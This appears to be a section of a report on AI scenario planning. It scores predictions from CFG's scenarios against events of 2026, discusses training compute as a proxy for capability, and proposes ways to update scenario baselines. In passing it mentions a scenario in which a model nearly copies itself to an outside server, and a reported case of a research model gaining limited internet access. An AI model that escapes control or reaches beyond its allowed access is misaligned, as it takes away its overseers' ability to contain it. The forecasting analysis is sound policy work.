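Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out seven replacement scenarios. They harmonised emissions to 2023, asked modellers to stay close to current trends for 2024 and 2025, and let the storylines diverge only from 2026. In the previous round, the shared history ended in 2015 and the climate models finished running in 2020, when the first five years of the scenarios had already passed.

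| | Previous round | 2026 round |
|---|---|---|
| Last year of shared history | 2015 | 2023 |
| Highest pathway, CO₂ emissions in 2100 | 126 billion tonnes a year | 55 billion tonnes a year |
| Highest pathway, warming in 2100 | 4.7°C | 3.3°C |
| Lowest pathway, total CO₂ emissions 2024–2100 | About 110 billion tonnes | 310 billion tonnes |
| Lowest pathway, warming in 2100 | 1.5°C | 1.6°C |
| World population in 2100, middle storyline | About 8.9 billion | 9.9 billion |
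| Reference for judging new policy | No climate policy | Policies frozen at 2025 levels |

Cheap renewable energy and climate policy had made the highest emissions pathway implausible, and the lowest ones required emissions to start falling in 2020, which they didn't. Projected income per person in 2100 is now 10–25% lower in most storylines, a correction in the direction Burgess and colleagues had called for.

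Van Vuuren and colleagues assign no probabilities and warn that the future may fall outside their range. They also say that the pathway with frozen policies is not the most likely, which should make people less inclined to treat it as another "business as usual". Pielke, who co-wrote the Burgess study, describes the new highest pathway as exploratory and not a reference case.

AI scenario writers can copy the recent base year and the short period of agreed trends, but not the quality of the data, because the companies that build AI keep many of the most important figures private.

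### Ten statements from CFG's openings

The statements below come from the five openings in Özcan and colleagues, and their dates fall between late 2025 and late 2026. A statement counts as right if what it describes had happened by 5 December 2026, even if it happened later than the statement said, and as partly right if only some of it had. It is wrong if its date has arrived and the public evidence contradicts it, and undecided if that evidence is inconclusive. Invented company names don't count as errors.

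| Opening | Date in the story | Statement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Plateau | Mid-2026 | The largest public models take well over 10²⁷ operations to train | Undecided |
| The Plateau | Late 2026 | Progress levels off and an investment drought prevents larger models | Wrong |
| Big AI | By early 2026 | Chinese companies lack advanced chips and lose momentum | Partly right |
| Diplomacy | Late 2025 | Companies use much more capable models internally than they sell | Right |
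| Diplomacy | 2026 | A company reveals that its model nearly copied itself to an outside server | Partly right |
| Arms Race | Second half of 2026 | A leading model finds unknown flaws in widely used software | Right |
| Arms Race | Second half of 2026 | The US president starts a secret project with the three leading AI companies | Undecided |
| Arms Race | Second half of 2026 | Chinese companies stop publishing their models | Wrong |
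| Take-off | February 2026 | New AI agents bring a major leap in software engineering | Right |
| Take-off | Mid-2026 | China's leading open-source developer keeps publishing its models | Right |

The Plateau was wrong about both the technology and the investment drought. When Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, a test made of real freelance projects, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard. Anthropic reported 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Tom's Hardware (2026) put the capital spending of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon at about $410 billion in 2025 and $725 billion in 2026.

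The leap in software engineering described in Take-off happened very close to the date the scenario gave. METR figures cited by GO-Science imply that the length of software task leading models could complete about half the time doubled roughly every three months in the two years to February 2026. That is rapid growth more than a sudden leap, and CFG's claim that agents solved whole problems "in a single pass" was too strong for systems that failed about half of such tasks.

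CFG was also right about software flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reported more than 100,000 new flaws by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

The secret state project can't be scored, because the public record would look the same whether the project was well hidden or didn't exist. Related events are mixed evidence. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which would make the company an awkward partner. But in December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to limit their cryptography research to a small team coordinating with the agency.

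The two statements about publishing Chinese models come from different scenarios and contradict each other, so at least one had to be wrong. In November, The Record described a congressional report that found American companies, including Airbnb, adopting Chinese models that anyone can download. Chinese developers do depend on scarce chips, as Big AI says, but they had not fallen back. An American official told Reuters (November 2026) that they had narrowed the gap, mainly by training on the outputs of American models.

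In the case of Diplomacy, Axios (November 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell. It is less clear how large the gap was in late 2025, the date in the story. The statement about a model that nearly escaped is only partly right. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described pausing its most advanced training for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access, but did not report that the model had tried to copy itself.

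Four statements are right, two partly right, two wrong and two undecided. These totals don't measure CFG's accuracy, since they depend on which ten statements were chosen, and it is easier to predict that a company will carry on as before than that a president will start a secret project. The mixture of openings is more informative, because the software of Take-off, the security flaws of Arms Race and the hidden models of Diplomacy all arrived in the same year. A government that had decided by early 2026 which opening it was living in would have missed much of what followed.

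### Training compute as a poor proxy

CFG used the size of the largest training run as a proxy, or stand-in, for the scale of AI capability. From its starting estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 3, its growth rates give these sizes for the largest run completed in 2026:

- **The Plateau:** 4.6 × 10²⁶ × 2.5 × 1.75 ≈ 2 × 10²⁷ operations
- **Take-off:** 4.6 × 10²⁶ × 3.5 × 3.15 ≈ 5 × 10²⁷ operations

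Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than a quarter of CFG's starting value for 2024 and at most a twentieth of its figure for The Plateau in 2026. Kaplan adds that public estimates for these models have usually been too high.

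This shows that a model's capability can't be inferred from the size of its training run. Better methods explain much of the difference. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Over two years that is a factor of 36, so a run of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 could achieve what would have taken about 3.6 × 10²⁷ with the methods of 2024. That falls between CFG's figures for The Plateau and Take-off. CFG's curves may therefore be reasonable rough guides to capability even if they are wrong about the amount of computing.

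Kaplan's figure does not refute CFG's estimate for Grok 3, which another company built. The first statement in the scoring is undecided because CFG counts every developer and includes unreleased models, so Kaplan's figure cannot show that nobody completed a run above 10²⁷ operations in 2026. Computing power still matters, because companies need it for experiments as well as for the final run, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. CFG had warned that capability and training compute are not directly correlated.

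The mistake matters most where CFG turns the proxy into a rule. It counts an open-weight model as powerful only above 10²⁷ operations, and in Diplomacy the United States and China ban open models above the same limit. In Decentralised Mayhem, governments ban the publication of models above 10²⁶ operations. Most of the 2026 Claude models would fall below even the stricter limit. A law that used either limit would have missed some of the most capable systems in the world.

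### Which way the forecasts erred

Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, but they had reached 94% by September.

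This suggests that a writer who takes the average expert view as the baseline will probably start too low. The fastest story isn't necessarily the best starting point either, since real progress has been slower than in AI 2027. Todd's clearest examples also come from revenue and mathematics, where results are easy to count. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A writer might need to raise the baseline only for tasks with checkable answers.

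Scenarios could even make the opposite error about politics and expect change too soon. In Arms Race, one of CFG's five scenarios, Chinese companies stop publishing their models in late 2026. CFG offered this only as a possibility, but AI 2027 predicted that China would start merging its AI projects around a single company in mid-2026. Neither had happened. Writers who speed up the technology in a scenario because it was too slow should not automatically make governments act faster too.

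### What a wrong baseline does to the endings

If an event in the opening fails to happen, the endings are weakened only to the extent that they depend on it. For example, the opening has Chinese companies stop publishing their models, which they did not do, but Arms Race could still reach a crisis over Taiwan if both governments ran military AI projects. A reader can test this by removing the event and checking whether the decision at the branch point would still arise.

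A mistake about pace can change which options leaders have, because developments usually don't all speed up or slow down together. Suppose a story has AI automating research in 2029, the same year inspectors learn to verify a treaty. If the automation comes in 2027 but the inspection tools still take until 2029, leaders at the branch point won't have the option of a verifiable treaty that the writer gave them.

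People in the real world may also start from different baselines. For example, officials might expect public models to reach a dangerous level of skill in 12 months, while a company already has an internal model nine months ahead of its public one. The officials think they have a year to prepare, but they have three months. A scenario hides this problem if its opening gives every reader and character the same information. Writers can avoid this by stating what each actor knows, and game organisers can give the company and government teams different briefings.

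The worst error is one that removes the reason for every ending, as in The Plateau. FrontierAI stakes everything on one last training run because money is scarce and its competitors have stopped trying. With investment growing as it did in 2026, a company whose run failed could try again, and several competitors would be making their own attempts. A single failure would then not lead to A Bright Winter, and Decentralised Mayhem would not depend on a single success. Both endings lose their basis even though they are almost opposites, and a third ending to the same opening would too.

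Some comparisons still hold when the baseline is wrong. Suppose a team estimates that unemployment will be 9% without a retraining programme and 6% with it, then learns that both figures are 2 points too low. The true figures are 11% and 8%, so the programme still reduces unemployment by 3 points. But if unemployment is higher because AI has also taken the jobs that the programme trains people for, the true figures might be 11% and 10%, and the programme would reduce unemployment by only 1 point. The warning in Decentralised Mayhem that nobody can recall a published model remains useful whatever happens to investment.

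### Repairing the starting point

The simplest fix is to publish dated versions and keep the old ones available. GO-Science replaced its scenarios within three years, and climate modellers run a new round every six or seven. CFG published about three months after it stopped collecting material, which is quick by comparison but still a long time in AI. A scenario team could update the facts and the first year of each story much more often than it rewrites the endings.

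Revisions can be politically damaging. When the new climate pathways left out emissions as high as those in RCP8.5, President Trump announced that the UN's "top climate committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. As McSweeney and colleagues point out, the IPCC had neither made the pathway nor said this. Scenario writers can't prevent such misrepresentation, but it helps if they state from the start which scenarios are extreme and when they expect to replace them.

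Teams can also choose warning signs in advance, each with a threshold and a date. Suppose a planner considers The Plateau and Take-off equally likely at the start of 2026. The planner also thinks the largest technology companies have an 80% chance of raising their capital spending by more than half that year under Take-off, but only a 20% chance under The Plateau. If spending rises that much, the odds become 4 to 1 in favour of Take-off. This sign is useful because companies report their spending. The size of training runs is a poor sign because companies rarely disclose it, and a secret government project would be even harder to observe.

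Even a good sign can lag behind events. In The Plateau, companies finish huge data centres after the downturn begins because they have already paid for them. The Next Web (October 2026) reported that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more cash than their businesses brought in. An investment drought could still come in 2027 or 2028, so the planner should lower the odds of a plateau but not rule it out.

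Starting scenarios from different events protects against some errors. When The Plateau turned out to be wrong, CFG's readers still had Take-off, which described software engineering much more accurately. European AI "gigafactories" open in early 2026 in CFG's Big AI but are still unfinished in early 2028 in its Diplomacy, so a delay would not make every scenario wrong. But all five scenarios started from the same estimate of training compute, just as the baselines built on the climate storylines all assumed too much economic growth. A team should therefore vary the figures it is least sure of, even if that makes the futures harder to compare.

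The most thorough fix is to redo the comparison from a new starting point. For The Plateau, this would mean writing a new opening set in December 2026, with plentiful investment, and asking whether the original question still makes sense. The success of one training run would no longer matter much, and the more important question would be whether companies should publish models that can act as capable agents, because part of Decentralised Mayhem has already begun. In that story, criminals start using freely available models for mass cyberattacks at the end of 2027. CyberScoop (November 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, with attackers using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models.

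The real attacks have been milder so far. The Centre called them faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. A new pair of endings could start from these attacks and differ only in whether governments restrict the next generation of open models. Restriction might help in the old story but make little difference in the new one, because attackers could keep using the models they already have. Officials would then learn that the earlier advice depended on acting before capable models were widely available.
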